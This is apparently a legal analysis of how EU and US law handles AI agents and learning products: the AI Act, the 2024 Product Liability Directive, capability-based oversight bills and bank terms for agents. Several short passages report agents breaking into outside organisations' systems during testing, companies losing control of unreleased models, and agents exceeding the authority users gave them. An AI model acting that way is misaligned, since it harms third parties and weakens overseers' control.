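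The provider of recruitment software then carries out the conformity assessment itself and adds the CE mark, as a toaster manufacturer does. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need assessment by an independent body. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, monitor it after the sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

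### Planned changes

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

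The provider of the recruitment software could, for instance, document that it will retrain the program every three months on employers' hiring decisions, and set limits on errors and on differences between groups of applicants. Retraining within those limits would not need a new assessment, but using the program to decide which employees to dismiss would, because that is a different purpose.

The European rule resembles FDA's change plans for medical devices, but FDA reviews each plan, while providers of recruitment software approve their own. Self-approval is cheaper, but a provider could write a plan so vague that it covers almost any change.

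### The postponement

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. The regulation took effect on 27 July, and EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists it as in force.

| Rules | Date |
| --- | --- |
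| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider sells the first copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without certifying it. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes to old software, even changes that would make it safer. The exemption will help developers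 of AI agents less, because they update their products so often.

### Machines that keep learning

Autonomous products can be certified when they have a definite task, as factory machines do. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation sets requirements for autonomous and AI-driven machines and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

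The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that need an independent assessment. Two concern "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such safety systems built in. An example would be a robot arm that learns to recognise people and slows down when they come near. Its manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The controls must also keep the robot within its defined task and space, even as it learns.

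The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* points out that the regulation's wording covers AI safety systems without mentioning AI. The regulation also leaves "self-evolving behaviour" undefined. Intertek (2025), which sells testing services, asks whether the term covers only systems that learn after sale or also the far more common ones that finish learning in the factory. It thinks the term covers more than many engineers assume, though the ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrower reading.

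Customers can acquire duties too. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery after sale will have to assess the risk. A factory that substantially modifies a robot takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements would also have covered learning machines, but the 2026 regulation removed machinery from their direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it. Until the Commission acts, which could take until August 2028, learning machines will only have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

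### One agent, two tasks

Unlike a robot arm, an office agent often has no defined task. Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and a 40-person engineering firm subscribes to a general-purpose agent. On Monday the office manager asks it to draft letters to customers. On Tuesday the manager gives the same software 200 job applications and asks for the ten best candidates.

The law is simple to apply to Monday's task. The developer is the agent's provider because it sells the agent under its own name, and drafting letters is not a high-risk use. If the developer built the agent on another company's model, that company is the model's provider and has separate duties.

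For Tuesday, the answer depends on what the developer has said about the agent. If it advertised the agent for screening applicants, the agent was a high-risk system from the start and the developer should have certified it. If the developer ruled out recruitment, the firm may have become the provider under Article 25(1), which applies when a deployer modifies the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk.

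Many developers will state only a vague purpose, such as "for all your office work". Hiring is office work, so a regulator could say that the developer intended the system to be used for it. But the same reasoning would make almost every general assistant high-risk, because people can also use one to mark exams or assess loan applications. A developer would reply that Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems "intended to be used" for recruitment, and that a developer doesn't intend a use merely by failing to exclude it. That reading would give developers a reason to say as little as possible about what their systems are for.

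It is also unclear whether a user's instruction to an agent can modify its intended purpose. Article 25(1) can apply without any change to the software, and people change what a general-purpose system is for mainly by giving it instructions. Applicants screened by an agent also face the same risk of unfair treatment as those screened by specialised software. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a user who ignores the provider's instructions may only have misused the product. A court could distinguish a single request from a standing arrangement to screen every applicant, but the Act does not make that distinction.

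As the provider, the firm would need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software whose workings it has never seen. Under the 2026 regulation, the original developer stops being the provider of that system but must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. A developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Most developers will probably add that statement to their terms, which would leave firms like this one with the provider's duties but without the developer's help.

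| Task | Is the use high-risk? | Provider of the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft letters to customers | No | Developer |
| Put 200 CVs into the same format | Probably not, because this is a narrow procedural task | Developer |
| Rank applicants, as the developer advertised | Yes | Developer |
| Rank applicants, although the developer excluded recruitment | Yes, if the instruction changed the purpose | Probably the firm |
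| Clear the manager's inbox, where the agent finds applications and ranks them | Unclear | Unclear |

The inbox case is the hardest because nobody chose the high-risk use. The manager did not mention recruitment, and the developer may have excluded it. Article 25(1) applies to people and firms that modify a system's purpose, so a regulator would have to argue that the manager's broad instruction covered whatever the agent found in the inbox.

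The developer is better placed than the firm to solve this problem. It could make the agent recognise the uses in Annex III and either refuse them or stop and ask for confirmation. It could also certify the agent for some of those uses, since the list is finite. But testing for unfair hiring requires different data from testing for errors in exam marking, and the developer might have to repeat both tests whenever it replaced the underlying model.

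### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act addresses part of this gap with duties that do not depend on a model's purpose. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a rough proxy for its capabilities.

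These duties should lead the developer to test whether the model behind the office agent can help with a serious cyberattack. They are much less likely to reveal whether the model ranks women below equally qualified men, which a conformity assessment for recruitment should examine. The provider must notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk but does not need permission to release it.

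The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says the Commission asked several companies about their safety practices roughly three weeks after its powers began in August 2026. Uuk also describes a dispute over whether the Act is adequate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, says it is sufficient for autonomous agents, while Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, says companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models and criticises the Commission's enforcement. The Commission is also looking into reported incidents in which agents reached outside organisations during testing.

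In one area, the EU no longer relies only on a system's purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators whose capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions. A similar rule for recruitment could require developers either to certify their agents for screening applicants or to take reasonable steps to prevent that use. But developers might then block useful and harmless work with CVs.

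### Checking models by capability

American proposals begin with the model's capabilities. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most advanced models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Anthropic was forced to withdraw its models that same month.

Five Democratic senators objected to how the government was using its influence. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, criticises the unclear standards for judging whether a model threatens national security. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), also from her office, the senators asked which legal powers the administration would use and which officials would decide on releases. The AI Act at least gives developers a list of high-risk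 uses.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have independent organisations test advanced models and require developers to get approval before releasing them. They consider this a formal version of the administration's current approach. Schiff had earlier argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes an earlier bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made developers take part in a safety evaluation before their models entered commerce.

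Two rival proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent testers but set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress has passed none of the three.

The best argument for checking capability is that a developer cannot escape the check by describing its product carefully. A single evaluation also covers the model in every product built on it, so an engineering firm need not evaluate a model it cannot inspect. Checking before release matters for models with published weights too, as Microsoft's WizardLM-2 showed. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a group of organisations argued that evaluations must be independent and mandatory because AI companies had not been fully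 open about losing control of unreleased models.

The same capability can be useful or dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them, so a regulator must decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the risk-utility test for whether a loader is badly designed, but the loader had a known job and engineers could describe a safer alternative. A general-purpose model's benefits and risks depend on uses that nobody can list in full.

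The risk from an agent also depends on what it can access. A model that is harmless when it drafts letters may be dangerous when it can change a hospital's patient records, and the deployer often decides on that access after release. Approval by capability would also give officials great power over companies and could delay useful updates. Certification by purpose is better suited to harms such as unfair hiring, because testers can compare the system's decisions with a known standard. It also leaves low-risk products largely alone, but it requires someone to specify the purpose before the agent starts work.

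A rule triggered by release also does not address harm that occurs while the developer is still testing the model. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company deploys a model internally as well as before it releases one. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

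## The European Product Liability Directive of 2024

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the fullest attempt by any legislature to adapt product liability to software. It replaces the 1985 directive but keeps strict liability for defective products. The main changes concern the old assumptions that a product is finished when it goes on sale and that an injured person can prove what was wrong with it.

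The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the original text said after 9 December. The 1985 rules cover only products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Courts will apply both sets of rules for years, because a product that reached the market in November 2026 can lead to a claim under the old rules until November 2036.

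### Software, services and information

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024) makes software a product. The recitals, which explain an EU law's purpose and guide courts in interpreting it, add that this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or on the maker's servers. Describing ChatGPT as a service, as OpenAI does, would therefore not exempt it from the European rules.

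The directive does not cover services as such, but a digital service counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. One example in the recitals is the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Internet access does not count as a component, but a product that becomes dangerous when the connection fails may be defective.

Information is not a product either. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product, much as an American court had held for the mushroom encyclopedia. The new directive keeps this exclusion for the content of digital files such as e-books. It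 does not specify how to treat a chatbot, which is software but may cause harm only through bad advice. A claimant would argue that the software caused the harm by running as designed, while the developer would argue that the chatbot's answer is information, like the newspaper column.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. Supplying software in exchange for users' personal data can also count as commercial, so a free app is not automatically exempt. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption. The same doubt applies to AI companies that publish a model's weights for free while selling related services.

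Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract, which was already true under the 1985 directive. That directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million ECU. The new directive forbids caps, which is important for software because millions of copies may have the same defect.

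### Defects that appear after sale

A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that the law requires. The 1985 directive named three circumstances for courts to consider, and the new one names nine, including the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

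The directive's provision on learning makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that the design was sound and the product later learnt something bad. A product that learns is still defective only if it is less safe than the public can expect. The provision does not deal directly with an AI agent that does something strange while running unchanged software. A claimant in that case would rely on the general test of defectiveness and on a recital under which the public may expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

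The most important change concerns the defence for later defects, meaning those that probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 of the new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from any of these sources and the source is within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates
- a related digital service
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
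- a substantial modification

A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either itself or through another firm. Control also covers components that other companies supply with the manufacturer's consent. In an example from the recitals, a manufacturer advertises a smart television as including a video app that the buyer must download from a third party's website. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer.

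Manufacturers therefore keep control of most connected goods, and of any AI system that runs on its developer's servers, for as long as the product lasts. After an update like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses, the manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that the defect did not exist when the car was sold.

The rule on missing updates has a similar effect. A manufacturer that leaves a known security hole open cannot avoid liability by saying that the hole became dangerous only after the sale, even though the directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. If a hacker exploits the hole, that does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

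It is less clear when control ends. The definition depends on what the manufacturer is able to do, and a firm that announces the end of support for a ten-year-old appliance could usually still send it an update. A firm could give up that ability altogether and regain its defence for later defects. But it could then no longer repair faults remotely, and some other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices, make manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a product's life.

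A substantially modified product counts as a new product. Where product-safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, courts apply it. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can meet this test. A company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. This would probably apply to a firm that retrains a published AI model for a riskier use and sells the result. A family that teaches its robot unsafe behaviour does not become a manufacturer, because it is not supplying the robot commercially.

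### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can now ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in a form others can understand. Defendants can ask the court to order disclosure from claimants on similar terms.

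This is a large change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the change goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to Reed Smith.

Under Article 10, a manufacturer that fails to disclose the evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective, even if it did not act in bad faith. A European court dealing with Tesla's failure to produce crash data might have presumed a defect even if it accepted that Tesla had made an honest mistake.

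Courts must also presume a defect if the product does not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. Such rules include requirements that the product keep logs, so a manufacturer cannot benefit from having recorded nothing. For obvious malfunctions, the recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, as in the Escola case. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

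The most important presumption for AI covers cases that are too complex to prove in the ordinary way. The claimant must face "excessive difficulties" even after disclosure and show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes whatever the claimant could not fully prove. The recitals list machine learning among the sources of complexity. A claimant need not explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

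Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. The burden of proof moves less readily than under California's rule in the Barker case, because European claimants must first meet certain conditions for a presumption to apply. Businesses still find the rules uncertain. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

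### Risks that nobody could have discovered

The new directive also keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects. A firm must show that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just that the firm itself was unaware of it.

Under the 1985 directive, the defence that a defect could not have been discovered depended on what was known when the producer put the product into circulation. The new directive extends the relevant time to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. If researchers discover in 2029 that a type of software learns dangerous habits, a manufacturer still updating software it sold in 2027 cannot rely on what people knew then. Article 11 refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control, so a manufacturer might argue that it can choose between them, but the recital explaining the defence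 mentions only the period of control.

How useful the defence is for AI depends on how a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a particular robot would learn to speed up in a particular hallway. But engineers have long known that learning systems can pick up unsafe behaviour, and a court that described the defect that way would reject the defence.

### A robot injures a visitor

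Suppose a family buys a robot that carries laundry and dishes. It learns the family's routines, and its manufacturer can update it over the internet. In its third year it learns that the hallway is usually empty in the evening and starts to move faster there. Three years after the purchase, it collides with a visitor, who falls and breaks her wrist.

If the robot reached the market in November 2026, the 1985 rules apply. If it did so in January 2027, the new ones do.

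| Issue | Robot from November 2026 | Robot from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the robot's records | Depends on national procedure | The visitor must make her claim plausible, and the court can then order disclosure |
| Defect | The visitor must prove it | The visitor must prove it or qualify for a presumption, which the manufacturer may rebut |
| Causal link | The visitor must prove it | The same as for the defect |
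| Defect that arose after sale | The manufacturer wins if it shows that this is probable | No defence, because the manufacturer controls the software |
| Undiscoverable risk | The manufacturer must show that nobody could have found the defect in November 2026 | The manufacturer must probably show that nobody could have found it before the accident |
| Final date for starting a claim | November 2036 | January 2037 |

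Under both sets of rules, the visitor also has to sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

Under the old rules, she can easily show that the robot hit her but may be unable to show why. The robot belongs to her hosts, and the records of what it learnt may be on the manufacturer's servers. Even if she obtains them and proves that the robot was moving too fast for a home, the manufacturer can answer that it was slow when it left the factory and learnt to speed up later. She could reply that software capable of learning this was defective from the start. A court might agree, but the 1985 directive gives no guidance on learning, so she could lose even though everyone accepts that the robot was dangerous by the time it hit her.

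Under the new rules, a video from the hallway and a doctor's report should make her claim plausible enough for disclosure. If the manufacturer withholds the robot's records, the court presumes a defect. Suppose it hands them over, but they are hard to interpret, and her expert concludes there is a 65 per cent chance that the robot had learnt to exceed a safe speed. Many European courts require a high degree of probability. If this court normally required about 90 per cent, she would lose under the old rules. Under the new ones, if the court accepts that the defect is excessively difficult to prove, 65 per cent should be enough to presume it. The manufacturer then has to prove that the robot was safe.

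The manufacturer might also say that the visitor tripped on a rug before the robot touched her. Suppose there is a 65 per cent chance that the robot was defective and, if it was, a 65 per cent chance that the defect caused her fall. The chance that a defect caused the fall is then

0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42

Article 10 appears to let the court presume both the defect and the causal link, because each is likely on its own. The manufacturer could therefore have to pay even though it is more likely than not that no defect caused the injury. This is the best objection to the double presumption, but the manufacturer knows more about the robot than anyone else and can rebut either presumption with better evidence.

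The manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later, because it could update the robot. The defence that the risk was undiscoverable would probably fail too if owners had already reported robots speeding up in other homes.

The case would be closer if the robot learnt entirely offline and the manufacturer could not update it. The manufacturer's control would then have ended at the sale, and it could again raise the later-defect defence. The visitor would have to argue, as under the old rules, that the robot's ability to learn dangerous behaviour was already a defect at the time of sale, although the provision on learning would now support her.

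Alternatively, the manufacturer might have issued an update that limited the robot's speed, which the family never installed. An injured owner who carelessly ignored an update can lose some or all of the compensation, but the family's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured visitor. The recitals do protect the manufacturer from liability for a missing update if installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, and it could still argue that this was the case. The visitor's better argument is that the learning software the manufacturer supplied was itself defective.

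### What the directive leaves out

The ten-year limit still runs from the date the product reached the market. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, but an ordinary update does not. If the robot from January 2027 injured someone in 2038 because of a minor update sent the week before, the manufacturer could argue that the claim expired in 2037. The claimant might reply that the update was a separate software product with its own ten-year limit. The directive does not settle this, although it otherwise holds manufacturers responsible for their updates.

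Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. It adds two kinds to the old list: medically recognised damage to psychological health, and the destruction or corruption of data. It also drops the 500 ECU threshold for property damage. Pure economic loss is not covered, so someone whose AI agent spends their savings badly cannot claim under the directive. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own either.

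The Directive treats work equipment and work data differently. If a robot knocks a laptop off a table, its owner can claim for the laptop unless she used it exclusively for work. She cannot claim for any files on it that she used for work, even if she also used them privately. She could therefore claim for lost family photographs but not for an address book that she also used for clients. She also could not claim for files she could restore from a backup free of charge.

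A manufacturer is not liable if it shows that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has yet supplied there. The directive may cover a company that uses its own AI system in its European business, but it does not cover harm during testing before any such use.

The directive makes it easier to find a defendant when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The manufacturer's authorised representative is now liable as well as the importer. If there is neither, the claimant can sue a fulfilment company that stores and ships the product. Shops and some online marketplaces now have a month to name a responsible firm or their own supplier. Claimants may still go unpaid if every liable firm is insolvent, as Character.AI's developer may turn out to be. Member states may set up a compensation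 fund for such cases but do not have to.

### Which countries are ready

EU directives do not apply directly between private parties, so each member state must transpose this one into national law by 9 December 2026. By early December, at least four of the 27 had adopted their laws. According to Reed Smith, Hungary was first, in December 2025, followed by Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Januschewsky reports that the government published it on 27 October.

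Many others looked likely to be late. Around August, Reed Smith counted twelve states with drafts, including Germany, seven that had taken only early steps, and five that had made no public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). The Netherlands and Slovakia were among the most advanced and expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria had a draft but still no government bill on 4 December. According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, Northern Ireland must meet the same deadline, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

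If a state is late in adopting the directive into national law, a person injured there generally cannot rely on the directive against a manufacturer. The national court must read the old law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and the injured person may be able to sue the state for its delay. Austria's draft would cover products from after 8 December 2026, so its parliament could still give the new protection to people injured later.

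National laws will also differ in content. The directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, with some exceptions. States decide how much compensation people receive for pain and suffering, and they may restrict the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, so the robot's manufacturer would be liable there even for a defect that no expert could have found. Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products.

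Some other differences between national laws may be unlawful. Finland and Sweden have drafted the presumption for complex cases in less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants there. Denmark wants to keep its own rules on distributors, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make a defective product dangerous. Only the Court of Justice can give a final ruling on whether the directive permits such variations, and a case may take years to reach the court.

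### The AI Liability Directive

The new directive leaves negligence to national law. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, on the same day as a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault. Companies as well as individuals could have used the second directive, and it would have covered any type of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination.

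Under the proposal, courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and what the AI system did.

If recruitment software wrongly ranks a woman near the bottom of a list, the 2024 directive does not help her, because it does not cover the loss of a job opportunity. She can sue under national law, but she may be unable to show that the developer's carelessness with its training data caused her low ranking. Under the proposal, she would have had to prove that the developer had breached a relevant duty on data quality, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, and that the ranking had kept her from getting the job. The court would then have presumed that the breach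 caused the ranking, unless the developer rebutted the presumption or showed that she had access to enough evidence to prove the link herself.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's effort to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive.

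The subject came up again after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses without full protection from such experiments. In a debate on 22 October 2026, the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about whether to revive the directive.

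Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to propose the law again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everybody expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who led Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, argued that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules and that more regulation would be a mistake. But Uuk names Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, among the members concerned about the gaps.

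Van Sparrentak's charger example supports the 2024 directive better than it supports a new law, because from 9 December the directive will cover an AI product that physically injures someone at home. The case for another law depends on the harms the directive leaves out, such as financial loss, discrimination, damage to businesses and accidents before release. Kokalari's argument does not address these harms. The AI Act mainly imposes duties that regulators enforce with fines, and it does not give injured people a right to compensation. Its high-risk rules also do not apply yet. But a breach of the Act can help a claimant under the 2024 directive or national law, so opponents of a new law can reasonably ask to see how the existing rules work together before more are added.

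Reviving the 2022 text would not fill all the gaps either. It presumed a link between a person's carelessness and an AI system's output, so the claimant first had to find someone who had been careless. If an agent caused harm even though its developer and user had both taken reasonable care, the court would have had no breach to link to the output.

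## A personal agent that loses its user's money

Consumers can now use AI agents to book travel and help with their finances. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, in September 2026. It can book travel, and users can connect their bank accounts to it for advice on balances and investments (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). When such an agent makes a mistake, its user usually loses money but nobody is hurt, and several firms may have contributed.

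Banks have reacted by restricting outside agents and holding customers responsible for what those agents do. On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Nine days later Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that unvetted agents were getting into accounts at American banks.

### The banks' terms

Under the 18 March 2026 version of its *Digital Services Agreement*, JPMorgan Chase treats anything an agent does with a customer's login as if the customer had done it. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". Customers must monitor their agents, because the bank does not promise to check whether a transaction makes sense. They must also keep proof that they withdrew an agent's permission in time.

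JPMorgan tightened these terms on 27 October, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. Third parties may no longer log in with a customer's credentials, and a customer who lets an outside agent log in anyway bears every loss. Citi's new terms make customers liable even if a hacker takes over the agent, but they do not apply to the bank's own agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced similar terms, effective 24 November.

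Wells Fargo adapted its rule on agents from an older one about people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had authorised to use their account, "including those you did not want or intend". A customer can sue a relative who overspends, but an agent has no money and no legal duties, so the customer has to pursue the company behind it.

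The banks have a reasonable argument, because customers can give an agent permission, or withdraw it, without the bank knowing. They also have a commercial motive, since agents that move savings to whichever bank pays the highest rate would make deposits more expensive for banks. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, has asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

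Federal law limits what the terms can do. Under Regulation E, a customer who loses a bank card and reports it within two business days is usually liable for no more than $50 of unauthorised transfers. But this protection generally doesn't cover transfers made by a person to whom the customer gave account access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A customer could argue that an agent is neither, and the bank would reply that the customer gave access to the company running the agent. Colliander writes that no court or regulator has decided whether an agent counts as an authorised intermediary. Lawyers expect lawsuits over agents' transactions, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

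Chase's customers may find it hard to bring such a lawsuit. Unless they opt out within 60 days of accepting the agreement, the bank can insist on private arbitration for all but small claims, and they cannot join a class action.

### One bad booking

Suppose a user asks her agent to book a refundable hotel room in Chicago for up to $350. The agent pays $300 for a non-refundable one. Her client then cancels their meeting, and the hotel keeps the money. The hotel had called the rate "flexible" on its website because guests could change the dates for a fee. A week earlier, the agent's provider had released an update that made the agent ask fewer questions before paying. The provider had built the agent on another company's model.

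| Party | What it controlled | What the user could prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | How it trained the model and when it changed it | Very little, because she cannot see which version ran or why it chose this room |
| Agent provider | The agent's instructions, tools, updates and logs | Her request, the booking and the lack of a question before payment |
| Hotel | The wording of its website and its refund policy | The wording, if she or the agent saved a copy |
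| Bank | Whether to accept the agent's login and make the payment | That it paid, but probably not that it had reason to refuse |
| User | The request, the price limit and the agent's access | That she asked for a refundable room |

Her best claim is against the agent provider, which could have asked for confirmation before a non-refundable purchase at almost no cost. Hong reports a similar safeguard at the German investment platform Scalable Capital, where customers can trade through ChatGPT and other assistants but must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot withdraw money.

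If a confirmation question would have stopped the booking, the provider cannot clear itself by blaming the hotel's wording or the model's reading of it. This holds even if a clearer website or a more careful model could also have prevented the mistake.

The small size of the loss is a bigger obstacle. The family in the Miami Tesla case could justify hiring a forensic expert to recover data from the car. Hiring one over a $300 loss wouldn't make sense, so a provider could make the same mistake thousands of times without facing a well-prepared claim.

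In Europe, the new product liability directive would treat the provider as the manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own brand. But the directive does not cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so the user could not use it to recover the loss from the provider.

### Why lost money is usually a matter for contract

The user has suffered pure economic loss, which American courts usually refuse to compensate under product liability or negligence. The leading case is East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), in which turbines on several supertankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships had to rely on their contracts.

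One reason for this rule is that buyers and sellers can decide between themselves who bears a financial risk. A provider could charge more for an agent that comes with refunds for mistaken purchases. Another reason is that financial losses can spread widely. If an agent wrongly cancels a conference, the hotel, nearby restaurants and taxi drivers all lose business. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against making a careless accountant liable to an "indeterminate class" of people. Economists add that a financial loss, unlike a burnt kitchen, is often someone else's gain. If a user loses $300 to a hotel, the hotel has the money.

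The argument about bargaining is weak for consumer agents, because a user cannot negotiate with her bank or her agent's provider and probably doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes. Contract law protects her only if it limits the terms that companies can impose. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and bars them from excluding that duty in their terms. American consumers often have less protection against "as-is" terms, though a provider that advertised its agent as safe with money could face a claim for deceptive advertising.

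### Is the user bound by the booking?

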